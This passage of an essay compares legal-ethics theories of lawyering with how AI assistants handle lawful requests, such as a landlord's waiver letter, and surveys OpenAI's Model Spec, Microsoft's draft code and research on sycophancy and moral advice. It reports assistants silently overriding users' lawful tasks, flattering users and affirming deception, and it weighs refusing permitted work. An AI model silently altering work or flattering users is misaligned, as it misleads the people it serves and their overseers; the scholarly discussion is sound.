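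A partisan assistant would write the letter. It would put the money and the deadline at the top and mention the tenant's right only in the form. It would not write that she has to move out, since that would be a lie and probably unlawful. It should also ask the landlord what he is trying to achieve, because he may not want to trick her. The defence lawyers in Spaulding v. Zimmerman seem to have made the mistake of never asking their client this. The assistant should also warn the landlord that a court might refuse to enforce a waiver the tenant didn't understand, but this warning is for his protection and he is free to ignore it.

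A morally activist assistant would first argue with the landlord, pointing out that the tenant could lose her home for £300 without knowing she had a choice. It would offer a draft with a sentence added to tell her that she may stay. If the landlord accepted the sentence, the assistant could make the rest of the letter as persuasive as he liked. If he refused, it would decline to write the letter. Luban's standard for breaking confidences, read literally, might even require it to tell the tenant. But if the landlord were a pensioner letting a single flat to a large company for its staff, Luban's exception for weak clients could let the assistant leave the company to find out its own rights.

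A justice-seeking assistant would first consider why the city lets tenants give up the right, presumably so that a tenant who would rather have the money can take it. A tenant who doesn't know she is giving anything up isn't making that trade, so the legal merits hardly support the waiver unless she understands it. The assistant would then ask whether anyone will check that she does. If a housing officer has to interview her before the waiver takes effect, the assistant can write the letter the landlord wants and leave the explaining to the officer. If nobody will check, it should state the right in the letter or decline to write the letter.

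So Luban's assistant and Simon's would often produce the same letter. They would differ if, say, the law exempted landlords who, like this one, live in the same building as the tenant. The tenant would then have no legal right that the letter could lead her to give up, and Simon's assistant could write it as asked. Luban's might still press the landlord to give her more time, because she would be homeless either way.

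An assistant could also add the extra sentence or soften the letter, then present the result as what the landlord asked for. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 language models for such silent overrides on lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms and a personnel policy. Neither critic of the partisan ideal offers much support for silent overrides. Luban wants the lawyer to argue with the client, which she can't do in secret, and Simon wants lawyers to act on reasons they could defend in public.

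### What the assistant doesn't know

All three assistants need facts that a chat rarely includes. The partisan assistant needs the fewest, but it still has to know which city's law applies and what the landlord wants.

The moral activist needs to know the tenant's side. The tenant may have told the landlord last month that she is leaving anyway, in which case the £300 would pay her to do what she already planned. She may have a lawyer, or nowhere else to go. A human lawyer could spend a few days reading the lease and earlier correspondence. An assistant can ask questions too, but the landlord will answer them.

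The request may come from someone other than the landlord, such as his letting agent, a law student, or the tenant herself, who wants to see what sort of letter to expect. If it is the tenant, a refusal hurts the person it was supposed to protect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that when a company builds OpenAI's model into its own software, the model can't detect whether there is a separate person at the other end.

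The justice-seeking assistant also needs information about how reliable the procedure is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model rarely has information about "what safeguards exist outside the model", or about the user's full situation and intent. Simon advises lawyers to rely on the process when they can't tell whether it has broken down. That advice suits a lawsuit, which has a judge and usually a second lawyer. But for a private letter, there may be no process to rely on unless the tenant starts one, and she won't if she doesn't know she has a right. A justice-seeking assistant that followed Simon's advice blindly would become a partisan one.

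When the assistant can't check what the landlord says, a draft with the extra sentence is safer than one without it. The sentence does the landlord almost no harm if the tenant already knows her rights, and it matters a great deal if she doesn't. If the assistant suggests it and he objects, that is some evidence that he is counting on her ignorance.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI trains its models to follow it. The first version came out in May 2024, and the revision of 29 October 2026 is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the previous one.

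At its centre is a chain of command, which ranks instructions by where they come from. Every principle in the document has one of five levels:

- **Root:** nobody can override it in a conversation.
- **System:** OpenAI can vary it, for example by product or by the user's age, but developers and users can't.
- **Developer:** a company building on the model can change it.
- **User:** the user can lift it by saying so.
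- **Guideline:** it gives way even to hints from the context.

Suppose the landlord uses an app made by a property-management company. The company is the developer, so if it tells the model to state tenants' rights in every letter, he can't make it leave them out. If the company gives no such instruction, the model follows his wishes, within the root and system rules. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. That competition may protect the landlord, but it does little for the tenant, who isn't a customer of anyone involved.

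The root rules probably don't help her either. They mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, exposure of private information and breaches of the law, and this letter is lawful. The 2025 version barred the model from refusing a request unless the chain of command required it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules by first asking the user to justify the business ethically. This is very close to the neutrality of the partisan ideal.

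OpenAI's defence of this neutrality also resembles Pepper's warning about an oligarchy of lawyers, except that OpenAI fears becoming something similar by itself. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2025 text also forbade a model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, which rules out the last step in Luban's scheme, telling the tenant.

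The 2025 version still allowed the first step. It compared the assistant to "a conscientious employee" who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. But it gave only two grounds for pushing back, a conflict with established principles and harm to the user's own interests. The model could therefore tell the landlord that a court might throw out the waiver. Whether it could object on the tenant's behalf depends on how broadly one reads "established principles".

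A less conspicuous passage may help her more. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to assume, when instructions are ambiguous, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. This is the opposite of the selfishness that Simon accused lawyers of assuming in their clients. Since the landlord never asked the model to hide the right, it could reasonably include the sentence about it and tell him it had done so. If he then says to take the sentence out, the default no longer applies. The default may also carry less weight now, because the October 2026 revision removed things like "kindness" and "love humanity", which OpenAI had classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) complains about the removal in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

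The revision reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. But in a passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because doing so risks paternalism.

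Care is the value most relevant to the tenant. It covers the circumstances of people affected by the work, including those who only appear in the task, and under it the model should follow the relevant social and professional norms. 日本時事新聞 also reports a rule that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms accept. This rule protects third parties less than it first appears to, because OpenAI moved it from the root level to the user level, where the landlord can give the permission himself. The tenant's loss also isn't really a side effect, because the letter's whole purpose is to get her to sign.

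For lawful requests, the Spec seems closer to the partisan ideal than to either alternative. The partisanship is mild, because the Spec doesn't require the model to use every legal advantage against the tenant, and because the model, unlike a partisan lawyer, must put a company's rules ahead of its user's wishes.

OpenAI's approach resembles contextual justice in form. OpenAI wants the model to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, much as Simon wants lawyers to read rules by their purposes, and its defaults resemble his rebuttable presumptions. But the model looks to the purposes of OpenAI, the developer and the user, whereas Simon's lawyer looks to the purposes of the law. Simon's lawyer sets a presumption aside when following it would be unjust, while a user can change most of OpenAI's defaults just by asking.

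The resemblance to moral activism mostly ends after the model has politely objected. A new root-level principle on human oversight requires the model to treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident, and not to place that judgement above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. Luban, by contrast, tells a lawyer who has made up her mind to stop letting her doubts hold her back.

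OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that measure how well models follow it, and OpenAI reported broad improvement over time. But the company still admitted in October that its models did not fully reflect the document. The Spec also leaves hard cases open. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of its new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The landlord's letter presents such a conflict, between faithfulness to him and care for her.

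### Microsoft's code and Anthropic's constitution

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft had published its own rulebook, the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, the month before. The draft puts human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

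The code deals well with excessive zeal. If the assistant could get the signature by Friday only by using an email account without permission, it would have to report that it had failed. Similarly, a partisan lawyer may pursue her client's aims only by lawful means. But the letter itself breaks no rule, and ranking human control first helps little when the human in control wants something unfair. Luban's lawyer also abandons tasks, but because she thinks they are wrong, whether or not a rule forbids them. OpenAI's revision also puts oversight at its highest level, so the two companies differ less on this point than their headings suggest.

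Anthropic relies more on character and judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's "deontological principles and rules of action", meaning duties and prohibitions, with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. He thinks OpenAI's revision may have widened the gap. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (Asscher and Musolesi, 2026) describes Anthropic's framework as drawing on established ethical guidelines, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and on non-Western traditions that stress collective responsibility and harmony.

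Of the three companies' approaches, this one is closest to moral activism. Luban also distrusts formulas and starts from general morality rather than the rules of a role. An assistant with a decent character would presumably notice the tenant without needing a clause about side effects.

The resemblance is still only partial. Saying that a model should have good character doesn't settle how much it should defer, which is what Luban and the partisans disagree about. Respect for other people's choices is also a virtue, and an assistant with a great deal of it might write the landlord's letter after one mild remark. Luban's lawyer also acts on her own convictions and may have to accept punishment for them, whereas a company chooses an assistant's character in training, and the assistant loses no client or licence when it refuses.

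### Taking the standard from law

A developer could try to avoid choosing a morality by taking the assistant's standards from law, an approach known as legal alignment. As with Simon's lawyer, the assistant would apply standards that the landlord already lives under and that elected representatives can change.

How far this model departs from partisanship depends on what counts as law. If the assistant only has to comply with legal rules, it can write the letter, because the rules allow the waiver and don't require the landlord to explain it. The Spec's ban on breaking applicable laws requires only this kind of compliance. If the assistant also has to read rules in light of their purposes, it will ask why the law lets tenants waive the right, and its approach will be close to Simon's.

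The fuller version also has the difficulties of Simon's approach. The assistant has to choose how broadly to look at the case, as with the benefits claimant's token rent, and its choice may reflect moral leanings it picked up in training. If the housing law is unjust, the assistant's standard will be unjust too. It also needs to know where the flat is to know which law applies. But an assistant can read the whole statute and its case law in seconds, so the method may be less exhausting for it than Luban thought it would be for lawyers, though this speed doesn't address his other complaint, about setting moral feelings aside.

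OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution and its case law, because broad principles can't cover every situation and rulings have to fill the gaps. Simon expected courts and professional bodies to make such rulings. OpenAI takes suggestions from the public, but it writes the principles, issues the rulings and trains the model that applies them. The Spec therefore partly resembles a legal system, but it has no separate legislature or court. A tenant who thought the model had treated her unfairly could send OpenAI feedback, but she couldn't appeal.

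### How roles and morals combine in a trained model

Whatever rules a company writes for a model, its initial training also includes an enormous amount of text about how lawyers, doctors and translators behave. Asscher and Musolesi argue that the model picks up professional ethics from this text, and that general principles such as fairness and well-being are too broad to guide particular roles. They think its behavior in a professional task is a point of balance, often a compromise, determined jointly by its professional ethics, its general ethics, the relationship between the two, and the situation.

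For the landlord's letter, the professional ethic might be a lawyer's partisanship, and the general ethic might be a dislike of exploiting ignorance. Many writers on professional ethics hold that the general ethic should take priority when the two conflict. Others think professional duties should be derived from ordinary morality in the first place. Asscher and Musolesi don't take sides, and they point out that no profession has a single agreed ethic. Lawyers, for example, disagree about partisanship. That disagreement makes OpenAI's instruction to follow professional norms hard to apply, since a model that consults the norms of legal practice will find both Freedman's view and Luban's.

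Asscher and Musolesi propose to find out which ethic a model favours by giving it a series of similar scenarios and comparing its responses. The landlord's request could be turned into such a series. One version would give the tenant a lawyer, another would make the right worth £50 instead of a home, and a third would add an officer who interviews every tenant. A partisan assistant's letter should stay much the same throughout. A moral activist's should change most when only £50 is at stake, and a justice-seeking assistant's should change most when the officer is added. This would be better evidence than asking a model which theory it prefers. Someone would still have to decide which pattern is right, and Asscher and Musolesi accept that both evaluating a model's professional ethics and changing them involve subjective choices.

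An experiment from June 2026 suggests that developers can train an ethical outlook into a model and have it carry over to new situations. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful. They then wrote four constitutions. Three were based on ethical theories, one each for consequentialism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics. The fourth, called Subordinate, adapted Aristotle's account of people fit only to serve, and required the model to obey humans and accept its assigned function.

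For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote the helpful model's answers to harmful requests, such as one about the best time of day to rob a shop. The researchers trained the small model on the rewritten answers. Four "broad" versions learned from 500 examples covering many kinds of harm, and eight "narrow" versions learned from 500 examples of one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. Every version also learned from 500 ordinary helpful examples. The researchers then measured safety with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a questionnaire to test whether each model endorsed the beliefs they would expect from its constitution.

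The narrow training made the models safer in general, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training examples. The models also took on the expected outlooks. For example, the narrowly trained consequentialist model agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with duty-based ones. But some constitutions carried over better than others, and those that did best after broad training didn't always do best after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test separately how well an ethical outlook extends to unfamiliar cases.

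If the result holds for larger models, training an assistant to be a partisan or a moral activist on a few kinds of task might make it behave that way in many others, so the choice between Luban and Simon would have effects beyond those tasks. However, agreeing with a statement about duty is very different from deciding what to put in a letter, and the harmful requests in the training data were mostly ones that any of the four constitutions would reject. None of the four describes a lawyer's role. Even the constitution of the Subordinate model, which might seem a natural partisan, directs it to serve humanity's good. The landlord and the tenant are both human, so that instruction doesn't settle which of them the assistant should serve when he wants her signature and she would want to know what she is signing away.

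## Moral advice to clients and unasked ethical comment from AI

A lawyer who has moral objections to a client's plan can explain them and still leave the decision to the client, which is called moral counselling. A partisan lawyer can do this as readily as a moral activist, but if the client isn't convinced, the partisan will carry out the plan, while the activist may refuse.

In *The Jurisprudential Turn in Legal Ethics* (2011), Kruse borrows a case from Wendel that helps to distinguish moral counselling from other ways of influencing a client. A mining company pays disability benefits to a former miner with black lung disease. The law presumed him totally disabled because he had a lung lesion. The benefits have since paid for a lung transplant, and the new lung has no lesion. On a creative reading of the statute, the company could stop paying for his anti-rejection drugs, and he would have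 to prove his disability in a slow administrative process.

If the company's lawyer explains this reading and its chances of success, she is giving legal advice. If she adds that the man could lose the lung while he waits for a ruling, and asks whether the company is willing to risk that, she is counselling it morally. If she argues for continuing the payments and keeps returning to the subject, she is trying to persuade it. If she makes the plan harder for the company to carry out, for example by delaying the paperwork, she is applying pressure. If she says she will resign if the company stops the payments, she is making a threat.

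These categories overlap. A lawyer who would really resign ought to tell the company early so that it can find someone else, but she might also use the same words as a threat. The client's position matters too, because a mining company can easily ignore a remark that would feel like an order to a tenant who has found only one lawyer willing to represent her.

### Model Rule 2.1

American states base their rules for lawyers largely on the American Bar Association's model rules. Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. It also allows her, but does not require her, to refer to moral, economic, social and political factors that may be relevant to the client's situation.

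In its official comments on the rule, the association says that narrow legal advice may be of little value when practical considerations, such as cost or the effects on other people, matter most. It doesn't regard a lawyer as a moral adviser as such, but it notes that moral considerations bear on most legal questions and may decisively influence how the law applies. A client can still ask for technical advice only. The lawyer may accept this request from an experienced client, but she may need to tell an inexperienced one that more than the law is at stake.

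Under the comments, a lawyer generally needn't give advice until the client asks. But if she knows that he is planning something that is likely to have serious legal consequences for him and relates to her work for him, she may have to warn him. She may also volunteer advice when that seems to be in his interest, though she has no duty to give advice he has indicated he doesn't want.

Lawyers are allowed to speak up, but they can have a duty to do so only when the client faces legal danger. The mining company's lawyer might have to warn it that a court could punish it for stopping the payments, but she would have no duty to mention the lung. As an experienced client, the company could also tell her to limit her advice to the law.

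Kruse reports that the early writers on legal ethics, including defenders of partisanship, thought lawyers had a professional duty to influence their clients morally, and disagreed mainly about how strongly and when. Kruse objects that such a duty takes lawyers beyond their legal expertise and beyond their role as the client's agent, and that it limits clients by their lawyers' morals when only the law should limit them. These objections seem strong against persistent persuasion but weak against a single remark, because it takes no moral expertise to point out that a man may lose his lung, and the company remains free to decide.

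### Pepper's factory

A lawyer can also influence a client without mentioning morality. Kruse describes Stephen Pepper's example of a factory that may not discharge more than 0.050 grams of ammonia per litre into the groundwater. Its lawyer knows that the Environmental Protection Agency ignores violations below 0.075 grams, and that a first violation below 1.5 grams, thirty times the limit, leads only to a warning.

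Suppose the owner asks her what the limit is. If she says only that it is 0.050, he will probably buy equipment that meets it. If she also explains how the limit is enforced, he may buy something cheaper and aim for 0.074. Both answers are true, and both influence his decision. If she leaves out the enforcement, she also withholds something he would want to know and that a competitor may already have heard from its own lawyer.

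The effect grows when many lawyers give the same advice. Kruse argues that if lawyers throughout an industry routinely explain how lax enforcement is, the law in practice will match the limits of enforcement rather than those regulators intended.

Moral counselling partly resolves the lawyer's dilemma. The lawyer can give the owner all the information, and add that 0.050 is still the legal limit and that other people may drink the water. Kruse proposes that lawyers enable clients to decide how strictly to comply, based on the clients' own view of whether the law is legitimate. This respects the owner, but it makes the quality of his neighbours' water depend on his opinion of environmental regulation.

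An AI assistant faces the same choice when a factory manager asks it about the limit. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbade its models to pursue their own agenda by steering users, which could include concealing relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. Under that rule, a model may not hide the enforcement figures to further its own goal of protecting rivers. But the rule doesn't specify how prominently an honest answer should present the figures, and this may affect which equipment the manager buys.

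### Do lawyers give moral advice?

Nelson's survey covered lawyers in large Chicago firms. Research on divorce lawyers suggests that some moral advice may be hard to recognise because lawyers present it as realistic legal advice. The political scientist Lynn Mather and her colleagues Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman interviewed 163 divorce lawyers in Maine and New Hampshire for *Divorce Lawyers at Work* (2001). They found that the lawyers commonly tried to persuade clients to accept what local lawyers considered a reasonable settlement. For example, a lawyer who tells a husband that no judge will give him the house is giving legal advice, but may also be politely telling him that he is being greedy.

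Clients sometimes want more moral discussion than they get. For *Divorce Lawyers and Their Clients* (1995), Austin Sarat and William Felstiner recorded meetings between lawyers and clients. Clients kept talking about who was to blame for the marriage ending, and lawyers kept returning to the legal issues. But the clients mostly wanted to discuss their spouses' faults, so we can't infer much about how they would have reacted if their lawyers had brought up the clients' own faults. There is little evidence on that question.

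Legal education may be one reason lawyers hold back from giving clients moral advice. In *Constructing the Field of Professional Responsibility* (2001), Baron and Greenstein argue that American law schools teach even the ethics of the profession as a body of rules separate from ordinary morality. They say that teachers typically discourage students from criticising a court's decision as simply immoral, and that the standard first-year curriculum has no course specifically about justice or ethics. On the first day of law school, a teacher told one of them that it was the last time they would think like a human being. The article doesn't measure what graduates later tell clients.

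### What OpenAI wants its models to mention

A model that comments on a user's plans is in a similar position to a lawyer whose client has asked only for technical advice. In OpenAI's tobacco example, the model shouldn't ask the user to defend the business, but it can include relevant context. Any competent plan for a tobacco company has to deal with advertising restrictions, health warnings and the risk of lawsuits, so the harm done by smoking will appear in the plan as a business problem. The user gets this information without being lectured, but may not get much sense that the harm matters for its own sake.

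OpenAI applied a similar approach in 2025 when users asked moral questions directly. It said the model should describe the laws, social norms and cultural views on euthanasia, for example, without taking a stance, but should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that this neutrality might be controversial, and defended it by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is better to get a dog from a shelter or a breeder, and the bad answer recommends a shelter on ethical grounds. OpenAI thought the moralistic tone might alienate people with good reasons for choosing a breeder.

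The 2025 text called for the assistant to interrupt users much more readily for the sake of their own long-term goals. In one example, a user who is fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the approved answer, the assistant reminds the user that they are saving for a home, warns that quitting could delay the deposit, and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI labeled simply providing the letter a violation.

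Holding back the letter goes a little beyond counselling, since the user has to argue for it or ask again. A model could give the same warning and include the letter. The example also sits oddly with the tobacco company one, because the model is supposed to delay a letter to protect the user's savings when it shouldn't delay a business plan to protect smokers.

The October 2026 revision kept the emphasis on what the user would want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email, or who might recognise that a harder choice better serves "their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, the revision also added a principle about helping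 users understand things and decide for themselves. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that objectivity remains a strong default. Users can ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but it shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they would like it.

Under these rules, the model still has no reason to lecture a user who asks for a tobacco business plan. But the phrase about deeper commitments allows more moral counselling. If the user had said earlier that they wanted a career that improved people's health, the model could ask how the tobacco company fits with that. It would have no similar basis for asking a user who had never expressed such a commitment. The new value of care might still lead the model to mention the smokers, but OpenAI's examples show the influence of the user's own goals more clearly.

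### How AI moral advice changes people's judgments

Experiments with chatbots cast some doubt on moral counselling's assumption that people weigh advice and then decide for themselves. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Before answering, participants read advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgments shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

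In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether giving reasons makes people more likely to follow moral advice. Participants followed advice without an argument as readily as advice with one, including when they thought the adviser was human. The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, an assistant can't assume that it has left a decision to the user just because it has explained its reasons. But the dilemmas were imaginary and the participants had nothing to lose, so a landlord who stands to gain from a higher rent may be harder to persuade.

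Assistants also often have the opposite fault and approve of whatever the user did. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also compared two kinds of model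 with each other, so they can't show how much either one changed people's minds compared with asking nobody.

A related test by Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* (2025), gave models both sides of the same moral conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told each side it was not in the wrong. A landlord and his tenant could both leave the same assistant feeling justified and less inclined to settle.

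Users like flattery, which creates a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of a gap between a developer's rules and a model's behavior. Under OpenAI's rules, the model was supposed to be a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

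The models in these studies are old, but flattery has not gone away. On the day OpenAI published the revised Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 in its chat product to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, the change covered users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the fallback model they use after reaching their message limits.

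### Lectures and useful comments

People don't seem to object to moral advice from AI as such. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column, and the participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But the column's letter writers had asked for advice, and the participants were judging answers to somebody else's dilemma. Someone who asks for a business plan and gets a warning about smoking didn't ask for that advice, and the warning is addressed to them.

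Research on refusals gives some indirect evidence about unwanted comment. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people evaluate different ways of responding to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without the dangerous details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The way the model responded affected perceptions far more than the user's motive did. This suggests that people accept limits more readily when they still get some help, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of moralising.

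OpenAI has long assumed that users dislike being lectured. In 2025 it told its models never to be preachy when refusing, and warned that users may find excessive disclaimers condescending. It put both rules in the section on style. According to KIberblick, it has since removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style can depend more on users' preferences. Those preferences are an imperfect guide, because participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise.

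An unasked comment is most likely to be worth making if it tells the user something new, could affect the decision, is brief, and comes only once. Suppose a café owner pastes in his messages with a part-time worker and asks for a text cancelling her Saturday shifts from this week. In one message, she mentioned that she had just paid for a month of Saturday childcare. The assistant can write the text and add a line that mentions the childcare and asks whether he would rather start next month. He may have missed her message, and it gives him a reason to change the date. If he still wants to start this week, the assistant should drop the subject. A reminder that low-paid workers need stable hours would be much less useful, since he surely knows that already.

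Making a comment only once is hard for an assistant that doesn't remember earlier conversations. If a copywriter at a tobacco company opens a new conversation every morning, the assistant could repeat the same warning for years.

These conditions also fit moral counselling better than moral activism. A client may know how his plan will harm someone but prefer not to think about it, so Luban's lawyer would remind him. She would also raise a serious wrong more than once, and it would be hard to blame her if the miner's life were at stake.

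An ethical comment can help only if someone reads it. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to return exactly what the developer had requested, with no surrounding text, when another program would use the output. If the café owner's scheduling software requests the cancellation text and sends it automatically, the assistant has nobody to tell about the childcare.

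## The objection that the adviser overrides the person served

An assistant that writes the café owner's text and adds a line about childcare leaves the decision with him. If it moved the change to next month without telling him, he could fairly complain that it had taken over his business. "Paternalism" would be the wrong word for this, because the assistant would have acted for his worker's sake and not for his.

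### Paternalism and its neighbours

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice without consent, for that person's own good. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, imagines a law that makes motorists wear seat belts by barring unbelted motorists from suing for their injuries, even if another driver caused the crash. He also cites a Washington, D.C. law that allowed the authorities to hospitalise a mentally ill person who was likely to injure "himself or others", which is paternalistic only where it protects the patient rather than other people.

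According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the law could stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct was not substantially voluntary. Overriding a voluntary choice is called hard paternalism.

Suppose a woman wants to let her husband keep the house so that their divorce will be over sooner. If her lawyer delays her offer for a month because he thinks she will regret giving up the money, he is being paternalistic. If he delays it because he thinks divorce is a sin, he is imposing his morality on her. But if she wants to threaten a custody fight only to get more money, and he refuses to make the threat, he isn't being paternalistic, because he is protecting her husband and children from her and makes no claim to know what is good for her.

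A lawyer who refuses to do what a client asks could be dominating her, which means having power over her choices that she cannot check or contest. He isn't if he explains his refusal early and she can hire someone else, but he is if he falsely tells her that no court would hear a custody claim, even if the children are better off as a result.

The usual argument against paternalism is that adults are the best judges of their own interests. That argument supports leaving the client in control of the house, but it does not show that she has any special authority over what is good for her children.

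### The objection step by step

1. Within the law, the client has the right to decide what to pursue.
2. The adviser knows more than the client and controls much of what happens.
3. An adviser who uses that advantage to block or steer a lawful choice wrongs the client, even if the choice is a bad one.
4. Moral activism and contextual justice both tell advisers to do this.
5. Both models therefore lead advisers to wrong the people they serve.

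The professional rules support the first premise. New York's rules, which Open Casebook's *Unit 4* reproduces, require a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the aims of a case, including whether to settle or plead guilty. LSU Law's *Attorneys and Autonomy* extends the principle to a mentally ill homeless person's right to freeze under a bridge. But the right to decide does not entitle a client to every kind of help. The New York rules also let a lawyer refuse to take part in conduct she believes is unlawful, even if there is some argument that it is legal, and the official comments let her withdraw over a fundamental disagreement.

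How well the second premise holds depends on the client. A mining company can dismiss its lawyer and hire another within the week, while a frightened defendant may not know what to ask. Users of an AI assistant usually have far more information about their own lives than it does, and they can end the conversation, but they can't easily see what it left out of an answer.

On the third premise, the New York comments allow a little paternalism. A lawyer may sometimes delay telling a client something he would be likely to react to imprudently, such as a psychiatric diagnosis that his doctor thinks would harm him. But she may not withhold information to serve her own interests or a third party's, so a lawyer who hid the enforcement figures from Pepper's factory owner to protect the river would break the rules.

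### Luban's and Simon's answers

Luban can deny most of the fourth premise. The lawyer he describes mainly argues with the client, refuses to help or withdraws. A client who is refused loses that lawyer's help, but she can still choose to make the custody threat herself or find someone else who will. This answer is good when other help is available, but much weaker when there is no other lawyer she can go to.

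Luban allows some paternalism. Simon's *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy* (1991) summarises Luban's *Paternalism and the Legal Profession* (1981) as accepting that a lawyer may coerce a client for the client's own good if, among other conditions, the client's goal fails a minimal test of reasonableness. That would cover few clients. The objection is much stronger against Luban's "people's lawyer", who may manipulate the people she works with for the sake of a cause, because they can't refuse or argue with manipulation they haven't noticed.

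Simon first repeats his answer to defenders of partisanship, that other people have autonomy too. He then disputes the assumption in the third premise that an adviser could simply inform a client without steering the choice. He came to doubt this after the only criminal case he ever handled.

### Mrs. Jones's case

Mrs. Jones was a sixty-five-year-old black woman who worked as a housekeeper for the senior partner at Simon's firm near Boston. The police accused her of leaving the scene of a minor car accident without identifying herself. She said the other driver, a younger white woman, had hit her from behind and driven off. The police took the other driver's word without investigating. At the station they called Mrs. Jones by her first name and the other driver "Mrs. Strelski". They insisted on prosecuting even after Mrs. Strelski withdrew her complaint.

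The defence looked strong. Mrs. Jones's car had a dent in the back with a chip of the other car's paint, and outside the courthouse Simon found the other car, with a dent in the front and a chip of her paint. If she lost her trial before a judge, she could also have a new one before a jury. But Simon had never tried a case, so he brought in a friend who knew the traffic courts. Because the judge dealt with the police all the time, the friend dismissed Simon's plan to expose their racism and began negotiating.

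The prosecutor offered a plea that amounted to not contesting the charge. Mrs. Jones would get six months' probation and a criminal record, which she could apply to have sealed after a year. She would avoid the anxiety of one or two trials. If she lost both trials, she would lose her driving licence and probably pay a modest fine. She could also go to jail for up to six months, though both lawyers thought this very unlikely. The deal would deny her any vindication, which bothered Simon because she seemed to him to prize her dignity.

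Mrs. Jones had brought her minister to testify to her character. Simon spoke to the two of them for about ten minutes, and they spent half of that time arguing because they wanted him to tell her what to do and he refused, since the decision was hers. He then went through the advantages of the deal, followed by the disadvantages, and ended by saying that the deal would probably have no bad practical consequences, "but it wouldn't be total justice". They had seemed torn until then, but now they said together, "We want justice."

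Simon told his friend there was no deal. The friend asked to talk to Mrs. Jones himself. He covered the same considerations as Simon and didn't tell her what to do either, but he left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about jail and didn't mention justice. Mrs. Jones and her minister decided to accept the offer. Simon said nothing further, and she took the plea.

### Why neutral advice was not available

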